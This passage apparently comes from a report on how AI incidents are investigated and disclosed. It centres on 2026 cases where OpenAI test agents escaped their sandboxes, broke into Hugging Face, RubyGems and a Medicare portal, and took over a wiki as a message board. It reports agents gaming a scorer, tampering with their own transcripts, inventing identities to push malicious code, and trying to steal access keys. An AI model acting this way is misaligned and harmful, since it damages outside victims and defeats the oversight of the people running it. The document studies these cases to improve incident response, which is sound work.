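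- **Test each main conclusion without the hidden evidence.** METR's account of how agents cooperated passes easily, because it quotes many of their messages. Its view of future bottlenecks at Anthropic does not.
- **See whether the investigator says which way the missing evidence points.** If it made the investigator more worried, the public evidence probably looks too reassuring.
- **Check for gaps that nobody marked as redactions.** These include summaries of internal data, requests that the developer refused, and participants who could leave without notice.
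- **Judge the reason given for each removal.** "Intellectual property" can mean a valuable training method or a minor detail about a test. A specific reason is easier to assess.
- **Read the notes under charts.** The investigator may have rounded or omitted numbers to satisfy the developer.
- **Ask who else has seen the full version.** Confirmation from a reviewer who does not depend on the developer for access is worth more than a second assurance from the investigator.

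## Publishing early or waiting for a fuller record

Each round of redactions or request for more data delays publication, and until then the public has only what the developer and the victim decide to release. But an investigator who publishes early may miss something important or get it wrong. METR wrote up the Hugging Face incident several times in August 2026 before publishing anything. Its report includes a timeline of what it had at each point, so readers can work out what METR gained by waiting.

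### Four weeks from first visit to publication

METR gives these dates:

| Date | Step | Transcripts METR held | OpenAI's time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | First visit | About 80, then about 285 | |
| August 1 | First draft | About 285 | Less than a day |
| August 2 | Revised draft | About 285 | |
| August 3 | METR proposes broader data | About 285 | |
| August 5–6 | Second visit | About 285 | |
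| August 7 | Expanded report | About 285 | About five days |
| August 13 | Revised report and new data request | About 285 | One day, on the data request |
| August 15–16 | Third visit | About 1,300 | |
| August 19 | Report expanded again | About 1,300 | About one day |
| August 21 | Revised report | About 1,300 | About three days |
| August 26 | Publication | About 1,300 | |

METR had access to the evidence for six days. Judging by the dates, it spent about another week writing and revising elsewhere, and OpenAI spent nine or ten days reviewing drafts. The longest review was useful to both organizations, because by the time OpenAI returned the August 7 report on August 12, it had also checked METR's estimate of how much data was missing and collected a larger set of transcripts.

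METR told OpenAI in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. It had worked mainly from a partial reconstruction of the message board, with about 150,000 entries, and received the full copy, with 1.2 million entries, late on the last day of its visit.

On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data that would make METR more confident it had seen all the activity relevant to the attack. METR called the proposal optional and, to save time, was willing to proceed with the data it had as long as it could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the faster option, explaining that reconstructing everything METR had asked for would take substantial extra time.

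The offer was honest with readers, who would have learned about the gaps, but it let the developer decide how complete the investigation would be. The faster course didn't last. By August 12, OpenAI had collected a more complete set. It was narrower than METR had proposed, but METR considered it close to complete for the period in scope.

METR's estimate of how much it had missed probably changed OpenAI's mind. During its second visit, METR estimated that its transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack, and it listed this as a limitation in the August 7 report. OpenAI repeated the measurement, got a similar answer and invited METR back to address the problem. A developer can accept a general caution about incomplete data, but publicly acknowledging that a report missed most of the attack is embarrassing for everyone involved.

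METR then asked for the new set and the information it would need to verify that the set was complete, and OpenAI agreed the next day to provide most of it. Other investigators should ask for both together.

### Measuring what was missing

A completeness estimate uses measurement to estimate what share of the relevant activity the investigator's data contains. METR could make one because it had two separate records of the same events, the message board and the transcripts. It drew messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. If the agent could not find an author, that author's transcript was probably missing.

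| Check | Messages traced | Authors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, second visit | 15 about the attack, out of 100 sampled | 3 (20%) | 7–45% |
| OpenAI, more detailed search | The same 15 | 6 (40%) | 20–64% |
| OpenAI, larger sample | About 300 about the attack, out of 2,000 sampled | 25% | 20–30% |
| METR, third visit | 100 of all kinds | 99 (99%) | 95–99.8% |

The intervals in the last column show how far chance alone could have moved each result. They use the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. If p is the share found, n the number of messages and z = 1.96, the interval is

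(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 in 15, this comes to (0.328 ± 0.240) / 1.256, or roughly 7% to 45%. METR was therefore right to call its share of the attack a minority, but it could not have told readers whether that share was closer to 7% or 45%.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error. OpenAI found twice as many authors for the same 15 messages by searching harder, so the quality of the search mattered about as much as the size of the sample. OpenAI's larger check provides the best early estimate. OpenAI traced 25% but put the share at roughly 30%, because a search always misses some authors.

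The 20% and 99% in the table are not directly comparable. The early checks counted only messages about attacking Hugging Face, while the last one counted messages of every kind, including questions, ideas and plans for other ways to cheat. By then METR had also improved its search by telling the AI agent to try another method whenever it failed. In the last check, METR also accepted some authors from context, such as a name in the message, without finding the moment when the author wrote it. The improvement was certainly large, but its exact size is unknown.

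The way OpenAI selected the transcripts explains most of it. OpenAI chose the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. For the third visit, it used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. An outsider can understand and question a rule like that more easily than a list of suspicious keywords.

In the final sample, METR found the exact action behind 93 messages and attributed six more to an agent or to a script an agent had written. Two of those six came from an agent that had lost part of its record in a container reset and noticed messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending. Only one message had no identified author. The categories in METR's published breakdown add up to 101 messages, so one count must be wrong.

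Identifying which agents were active is easier than getting a complete record of what they did. Some transcripts stopped early and others had gaps from resets, so METR gives two figures. The agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but the data contains only a bit over 90% of that activity. An investigator who quoted only the higher figure would mislead readers about how complete the record is.

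Tracing messages would also barely register an agent that did serious damage but posted little, and would miss one that communicated only through other channels. An investigator with access to the victim's server logs could reduce this problem by also tracing a sample of the hostile actions recorded there.

### What an August 7 publication would have missed

METR could not in practice have published on August 7, because OpenAI had not yet made its redactions. The redactions arrived on August 12, and METR had a revised version ready on the evening of August 13. Publishing that evening would have saved a little under two weeks.

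That report would still have been worth reading, because by then METR had decoded many of the files that agents shared, worked out roughly when the agents acted, and sorted the messages into basic categories. It also better understood how agents reasoned about ethical limits.

The biggest omission from an early report would have been transcript tampering, which METR discovered only on its third visit. METR also could not have counted the roughly 700 attackers from a set of 285 transcripts, and it was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. It pieced together the history of the agents' large joint projects only after it could see which agents had written and read each message.

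If METR had published before its third visit, the report could also have contained a mistake. Many messages included the word "PHASEONE", which METR took to be a stage of some large project. On the third visit it learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Readers of the earlier report might have believed that the agents had a formal plan with phases, and would not have known that one agent was doing much of the organising.

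More data was only part of the remedy. If tampering was as common in the first 285 transcripts as in the full set, about 20 of them contained it. METR had those transcripts for two weeks, but its early search for deception did not find the tampering. A completeness estimate shows how much of the record the investigators had, but readers also need to know how well that material was examined.

This suggests that an investigator with transcripts from about a quarter of the attack can safely publish confirmed events, but should be very reluctant to report that agents never did something. Once METR had verified that agents broke into Hugging Face, no later evidence was going to change that. But more data could overturn a finding that something did not happen, or a claim about how common a behavior was.

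### OpenAI's successive accounts

The public had some information while METR worked. OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its role on July 21 and later added dated updates to the same post. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) covers an announcement later in August.

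| Date | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|
| July 21 | Its models attacked Hugging Face during a test, after using an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet |
| July 28 | The main model was a research prototype never meant for release; the software was Artifactory; agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services |
| July 29 | The security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check its findings, and METR and Redwood were examining the models' behaviour |
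| August 5 | Agents had coordinated through a message board, and such activity had begun in May |
| August 18 | It had paused some training for two weeks |
| August 26 | A full technical report and a summary, with the warning signs it had missed, how it found out, and its plans to prevent a repeat |

Some of these additions clarified what OpenAI had left vague in July. It had called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. It had also referred to "a combination of OpenAI models" but named only one, so readers could not tell how many there were. The August report puts the number at two for the Hugging Face intrusion.

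OpenAI's first account of its own detection was accurate but easy to misread, because OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally but gave no date. The technical report gives the dates. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and it did not connect the two events until July 20.

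The technical report also revealed that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious network activity on June 27. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This is the most useful addition for other developers, because many of their on-call teams will face the same decision.

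OpenAI left some things it already knew out of its early accounts. Its responders began closing off the agents' administrator access to one of its research clusters in the first hours of July 20. The July 21 post described agents gaining greater privileges inside OpenAI's research environment on their way to the internet, but neither it nor the July 28 update mentioned the later takeover of the cluster. The public heard about that at Black Hat. OpenAI may have had a good security reason to wait, since it was still rebuilding its systems. But each update in a series reflects what the developer has decided to release as well as what it has learned.

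The most important change was in the explanation of the attack's motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. By late August, METR had concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. In its August 26 summary, OpenAI acknowledged the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer but still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

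METR's account and OpenAI's July explanation can both be true, of different agents. METR's AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or for other agents' transcripts. METR considers this distinction blurry. METR's account is more convincing for the attack as a whole, though OpenAI's explanation was more incomplete than false.

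The August accounts also have gaps. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and that the technical report contains none of the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. The summary published with the report does quote a few. OpenAI also did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

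### Anthropic's two scans

Anthropic published within days of finding incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's post, it began searching those tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it stopped all such tests the same day and had found three incidents by July 24. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published on July 30.

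Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". That figure counted only the runs Anthropic had found, though its exactness made the search look complete. To save time, the company had relied on AI agents to search, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering data for METR, was in that set. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January, although the July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

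Anthropic then ran a much wider scan in two stages. The first covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The scan found the four known cases again, which is reassuring, but four are too few to show how often it misses one. All four came from exercises built by the same outside firm, so the scan might do worse on an incident that looked different. Anthropic could test this by planting artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan catches. For the first scan, Anthropic could have drawn a random sample of test runs from a separate record, such as its computing bills, and checked how many were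 among the 141,006. That check would have been quick and might well have exposed the gap in July.

Anthropic also revised its first explanation. In July, it mainly blamed the configuration mistake that left the internet open. By August 31, in its account of its security changes, it blamed two alignment problems alongside the operational ones and warned that its analysis was unfinished. On September 9, after rerunning the models, it withdrew its July claims about what Claude had believed.

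Anthropic says its July analysis was weak because it wanted to disclose quickly. That aim was reasonable, and the three incidents it reported were all real. It could have reported them just as quickly and said that it did not yet know why the models had behaved as they did.

### What delay costs

Victims have the most urgent claim to information, but much of what they need can reach them privately. OpenAI reported one flaw in Artifactory to JFrog, its maker, on July 6, about three weeks before it named the software in public. Anthropic's July post covered three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the break-in. An investigator who discovers a victim the developer has not told should press the developer to notify that victim at once, and the access agreement should allow this without waiting for the report.

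A private notice does not meet all of a victim's needs. Hugging Face's customers wanted to know what had happened. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for the details of the hack to be released so that other companies could study and learn from them. OpenAI answered that it was conducting a thorough review. It had already promised a technical report but had not given a date, Fortune noted on July 24.

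When one developer delays publishing, others may leave the same problem undiscovered in their own systems. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's July 21 post, even though the post was short, vague about the models and incomplete about the motive. If OpenAI had published nothing until August 26, the organisations Claude had broken into might have waited another five weeks to find out. This is the best evidence in either case for publishing something early. Defenders also used the early updates. By July 31, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) had relayed the news that the incident affected more services than OpenAI first reported.

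METR's discovery of transcript tampering is a harder case. METR found the tampering on August 15 or 16 and published on August 26, so for about ten days other developers had no public warning that their agents might also be tampering with transcripts. That delay was probably tolerable, but a two-month review would not have been. An investigator should therefore negotiate the right to send other developers an urgent private warning.

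Lawmakers don't schedule their decisions around incident reports. An official from California's emergency office addressed legislators on August 10, before METR had found the evidence of tampering, so even a report published in early August could not have included it. But a report published in October would have come too late for both the auditing bills that Governor Newsom signed on September 9 and his September 18 order on the reporting rules.

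### What error costs

Mistakes in an early report can hurt companies that did nothing wrong. Hugging Face's detailed account, published on July 27, described agents using a system hosted by the cloud provider Modal. Within two days, Hugging Face had to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal itself (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that Hugging Face made further corrections, revising the length it gave for the attack and its description of the datasets. On July 30 it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. Investigators can prevent many such errors with little effort by showing each named company the passage about it before publication.

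A wrong explanation is harder to catch, and it can lead developers to the wrong fix. If agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, a developer might reasonably keep the answers somewhere safer. That would do little to stop agents that already have the answer and are trying to fool the scorer. A developer that accepted Anthropic's July explanation would have checked its network settings, which was worth doing, but might have stopped there.

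The first published explanation of an incident is also hard to correct. Most media accounts said the agents had gone into Hugging Face mainly for the exam's answers, and five weeks after OpenAI's first post, METR and Redwood still had to explain to Fortune that this was not the main reason. A correction reaches fewer people than the original story, so investigators should be slower to publish claims about motive than claims about events.

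These two incidents suggest that publishing late is most harmful when it delays basic facts, and publishing early is most harmful when it leads to rushed explanations. An investigator can often avoid both problems by publishing the facts first and the explanations later.

### Publishing in stages

Staged publication means releasing confirmed facts first and the analysis later, with dated corrections in between, much as aviation investigators do when they issue a preliminary report. For an AI incident, it could work like this:

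1. On the first day, the investigator publishes the scope and terms. This requires no findings, and critics can object to the dates or questions while there is still time to change them.
2. Once people have checked the main events against the original records, the investigator publishes those events with a completeness estimate and a list of open questions. It leaves out motive, or marks it clearly as provisional.
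3. The full report adds the analysis, and lists everything in the earlier version that turned out to be wrong.

The way an organisation makes corrections matters as much as how soon it makes them. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its July 21 post and left the original text below. Readers can see what it added and when, but the original text still gives the old account of the motive without a warning. Forlini describes Hugging Face as having "quietly updated" its post to clear Modal, and a reader who had seen the first version might never have known about the change. Anthropic's September correction was the most candid, because it repeated the July claim, withdrew it and explained how the mistake had happened. The best practice would be to write a correction like Anthropic's and put a dated note at the top of the old post, where people who follow old links will find it.

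Publishing in stages has drawbacks. The developer has to review every version, and METR's reviews took up to five days each. Writing an interim report also takes investigators away from the evidence, which matters when they have only six days with it. More seriously, the developer may lose interest after the first report comes out. OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts while METR's report was still unpublished and openly incomplete. If METR had already published, OpenAI might have felt more pressure to fill the gap, or it might have considered the matter closed. The access agreement can reduce this risk by setting a date for the interim report, limiting how long the developer has to redact it, and guaranteeing access afterwards.

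In the Hugging Face case, METR was probably right to wait. OpenAI had already made the basic facts public by August 5, nobody needed METR's report to stop an attack in progress, and METR made one of its most important findings by waiting less than two more weeks. An interim report would have given readers independent confirmation of the message board sooner, but not much else they could act on.

The case for an interim report is stronger in METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. Until METR publishes its findings, the public has to rely on Anthropic, which has already changed its explanation once. Even a short statement of what METR has confirmed so far and how much of the record it has seen would help.

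## Disclosure by victims, journalists, employees and testers

Much of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 came from people who had no access agreement with the developer. Victims and outside researchers can publish without permission, but they rarely see a model's reasoning. Testers and employees may see it, but they have usually signed agreements that limit what they can say.

### What a victim's logs can show

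Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, three days after the attack ended. By then the company had used AI agents to work out, from a log of more than 17,000 events, what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. This took hours rather than days. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. METR ran into similar filters at OpenAI two weeks later, so anyone who expects to analyse an attack with AI should have a suitable model ready.

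Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier (2026) quotes the account's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company could say with some confidence that the only customer content the intruder had reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. Most of the actions failed. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

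Hugging Face had so much detail partly because of luck. The agents had used a sandbox on another company's infrastructure as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while fighting the intrusion. Most victims would have only records of what reached their own servers.

Even a complete set of server logs would not contain the agents' reasoning, because a model writes its chain of thought on machines that the developer controls and only the resulting commands reach the victim. Hugging Face therefore had to infer the motive, and said so. It inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, whereas METR (2026) later found in the transcripts that they were interested in the scorer. An agent with either aim might well search the same servers and open the same files, so more log analysis would probably not have shown which aim the agents had.

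Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", while METR counted about 700 agents. Logs record connections and commands, and it can be very hard to tell from them how many agents were involved or whether they worked together.

### Three incidents that OpenAI had not announced

In September 2026, the public learned of three more incidents involving OpenAI's agents. All three had happened before OpenAI first acknowledged the Hugging Face attack.

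| | German wiki | RubyGems | Australian health portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When agents were active | May 24 to July 2 | From May 11 | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) |
| Earliest public sign that OpenAI knew | Visits to the wiki from OpenAI addresses on June 21 | OpenAI's confirmation in September | An internal security record from August 12 or earlier |
| Who told the public | Researchers and Reuters, September 4 | Researchers, September 11 | The Australian government, September 24 |
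| OpenAI's explanation | The incident was unrelated to Hugging Face, and the industry had no clear reporting standard | The agents were doing benign tasks | It wanted to finish investigating first |

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers. Sydney Von Arx runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. Her team found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unsanctioned agents, and shared its report with Reuters before publishing it. The team got some of its leads by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for such message boards, according to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

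The agents had the ordinary research task of looking up facts online. They could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They had plenty of time for the first question, but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so sharing answers could help them a lot, and they found a way to do so on the wiki.

The researchers had strong evidence that these were OpenAI's agents even before the company confirmed it. Many had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Within minutes of an edit, the page was usually visited from an address that OpenAI publicly lists as belonging to its browsing tool.

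It is harder to establish who at OpenAI knew. People using internet addresses registered to OpenAI began visiting the wiki on June 21, and the agents almost completely stopped posting the next day. Very likely, some employees had found the activity and someone intervened, but visitor logs cannot show whether they told senior management. According to La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the September story and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if staff noticed in June and their superiors heard later. The date of OpenAI's incident report to the European Commission might help clarify this, but the Commission has declined to disclose it.

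OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on it. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident on September 5, but Fortune (2026) notes that it did not say when it had found out. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosure practices "need to expand". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company also promised to publish within weeks a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

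The researchers agree with OpenAI that the wiki agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But the wiki incident makes it harder to explain that attack by the fact that OpenAI had told its agents to hack something and had switched off their safety filters. The wiki agents had a harmless task, yet they too built a message board, cheated together and tried to get around their restrictions. METR could have made this comparison in August if it had known about the wiki and its scope had allowed it. The period it covered began four days after the wiki activity died down, though nothing public shows that OpenAI chose the date to keep the wiki out.

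Mowshowitz goes further and accuses OpenAI of a cover-up because its August 31 reply to Congress did not mention the wiki. He thinks one of Congress's questions clearly called for mentioning it. If he is right about the question and Reuters' sources are right about the timing, OpenAI's explanation does not excuse the omission, because Congress's questions were not limited to Hugging Face.

The researchers published their data as well as their conclusions, and Willison (2026) offered a searchable copy of the data the same day in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Readers can check this work much more thoroughly than METR's. But the team could not see the agents' chains of thought or tell whether the task was part of training or a test. It also depended on the agents choosing a public site that kept its edit history, and would probably not have noticed agents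 that used a private channel.

A week later, three of the same researchers connected OpenAI to an attack on RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. RubyGems had announced the attack on May 12 without knowing who was behind it. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı* reports that RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages and stopped accepting new users for four days. In September, RubyGems said it still could not prove from its own data that AI agents had made the packages.

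The researchers could make the connection because they had already studied the wiki. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and that the agents had retrieved 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. One agent had described its code as a "malicious crawler" in a comment. Public evidence rarely includes such a clue to an agent's thinking. The comment suggests that the agent knew how others would regard the code, but it doesn't explain why the agent went ahead.

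OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks". "Benign" describes the tasks they were assigned, but what the agents did to complete them included trying to steal users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded.

The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, thinks OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own records or found it and decided not to tell RubyGems. OpenAI could also have found the attack and been waiting to finish its investigation, as it says it did in Australia. Its statement does not make clear which of these happened.

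The Australian case is the best documented, because the minister responsible released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of past training and test runs. On September 10, the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

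The delay lasted 84 days. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach in about the first 55 days, and the Australian government had not noticed it either. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Services Australia. The agency took a day and a half to see the email and until September 15 to confirm that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

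OpenAI said it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It was reasonable to delay the full report to be thorough, but not to delay warning the agency, which could have started fixing the flaw after reading a few sentences. Until it did, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records.

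A senator could ask for the correspondence because this victim was a government agency, and the public got a record of the delays on both sides. A private victim could have kept the email to itself.

### Testers that hold their own records

AISI ran the tests in its July incident on its own machines, so it could begin investigating without asking Anthropic or OpenAI for evidence. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, and the institute ended all the runs within about an hour. It published a summary and a technical report by August 5. METR took four weeks from its first visit to OpenAI to publish, although it was investigating a far larger incident.

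AISI also chose the scope of its review. It examined all 122 runs, which involved seven models, and began auditing its earlier tests for similar behaviour. It reported that a Mythos 5 agent had invented several online identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created.

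The institute acknowledged that it had given the agents open internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, adds that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The firm also mentions commentators who suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. AISI's account is harder to dismiss as a stunt because it has no AI model to sell.

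A tester still depends on the developer for training records and continued use of the model. AISI can switch off the models' usual safety filters because the companies treat it as a trusted partner, and they could withdraw that permission. AISI's public summary does not describe the terms of its agreements with the companies.

Testing agreements commonly require the tester to keep details of unreleased models secret, and may require it to show the developer a draft or get permission before publishing, as METR had to for its gpt-oss review. A tester can therefore have a transcript on its own computer but not be free to quote the model's reasoning. Before testing begins, the tester should negotiate an exception for incidents that lets it warn victims immediately and publish what happened on its own systems, except for specific secrets the developer has identified.

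### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees can reveal things that logs don't record, such as who received a warning and what they did about it. Reuters relied partly on unnamed OpenAI employees for its wiki story. According to Fortune, these employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Four sources told Reuters that some OpenAI staff, including lawyers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claims about its lawyers false. The researchers' public data made the story much stronger, because readers cannot question anonymous sources or judge how much of the company those sources could see.

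Named employees are easier to assess but have more to lose. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety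 researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the letter the three published, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company refers to a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors.

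The two sides disagree less about the stated reason for the firings than about whether anyone broke the rules and whether that was the true motive. The Wall Street Journal's first report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also said that the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI has not published the details outsiders would need to judge. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can discover a real breach while investigating an employee it already finds troublesome.

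The dismissals may make future investigations harder, regardless of who is right. An employee who has read Korbak's account may hesitate to volunteer facts such as the existence of the earlier message boards, which METR heard about in its interviews.

### What whistleblower law protects

Under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken. California law does not normally protect an employee who reports to a private outside investigator.

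SB 53 adds protection for employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. The developer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop them, but they must report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem.

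METR is none of these, so if California law governed Korbak's employment, his internal warnings about monitoring would have a better claim to protection than his conversations with METR. He would have to show that he reasonably believed the warnings revealed a danger or violation that the law covers, and that they contributed to his dismissal. Under SB 53, OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court might protect his conversations with METR on other grounds, such as the general rule against dismissals that violate public policy, but an employee could not rely on that.

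Trade-secret law has the same gap. A federal statute gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not mention nonprofits that study AI.

European law is somewhat broader. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, protects reports made inside a company or to an authority. It also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when an authority has failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. A confidential conversation with METR does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

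British law deals with the situation more directly. If an employer has authorised a procedure for raising concerns with an outsider, a worker who uses it gets the same protection as one who goes to the employer. The concern must be of a kind the law covers, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. An access agreement that names METR as such an outsider could therefore protect a developer's staff in London who take these concerns to it.

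Elsewhere, investigators have to rely mostly on the contract. The developer should confirm in writing which employees may speak to the investigator, on which subjects and through which channels, and promise not to punish them for doing so. Before each interview, the investigator should tell the employee that whistleblower law may not cover the conversation, and that they may be better protected if they also report any concern about serious danger or lawbreaking to the Attorney General.

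## Whether to give investigators legal powers

A private investigator depends on a contract with the developer for its access, its right to publish and much of the protection for the employees it interviews, and the developer can refuse to sign. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create a federal body that would not need the developer's consent. They proposed this in the Guardian on September 8, 2026, about two weeks after METR and OpenAI published their reports.

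### What Arnold and Llerena propose

The new body would investigate serious AI incidents. Its proponents want it to have the authority to compel documents and testimony, the money and staff to examine the AI systems involved, and the ability to work with outside experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, which quotes the article at length. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

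Their proposal also limits the body's powers. It could open an investigation only after a clear trigger, and the investigation could cover only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information. One agency would have priority, so that a developer would not face several investigations of the same event.

OpenAI already faces inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has also sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. If the case survives, the nonprofit could obtain evidence through discovery. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according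 to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

Prosecutors can compel evidence, but they aim to decide whether someone broke the law. When California's attorney general served his subpoena, he said that developers whose models carry out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", according to the California Department of Justice. A company that receives such a demand will probably let its lawyers limit what it hands over.

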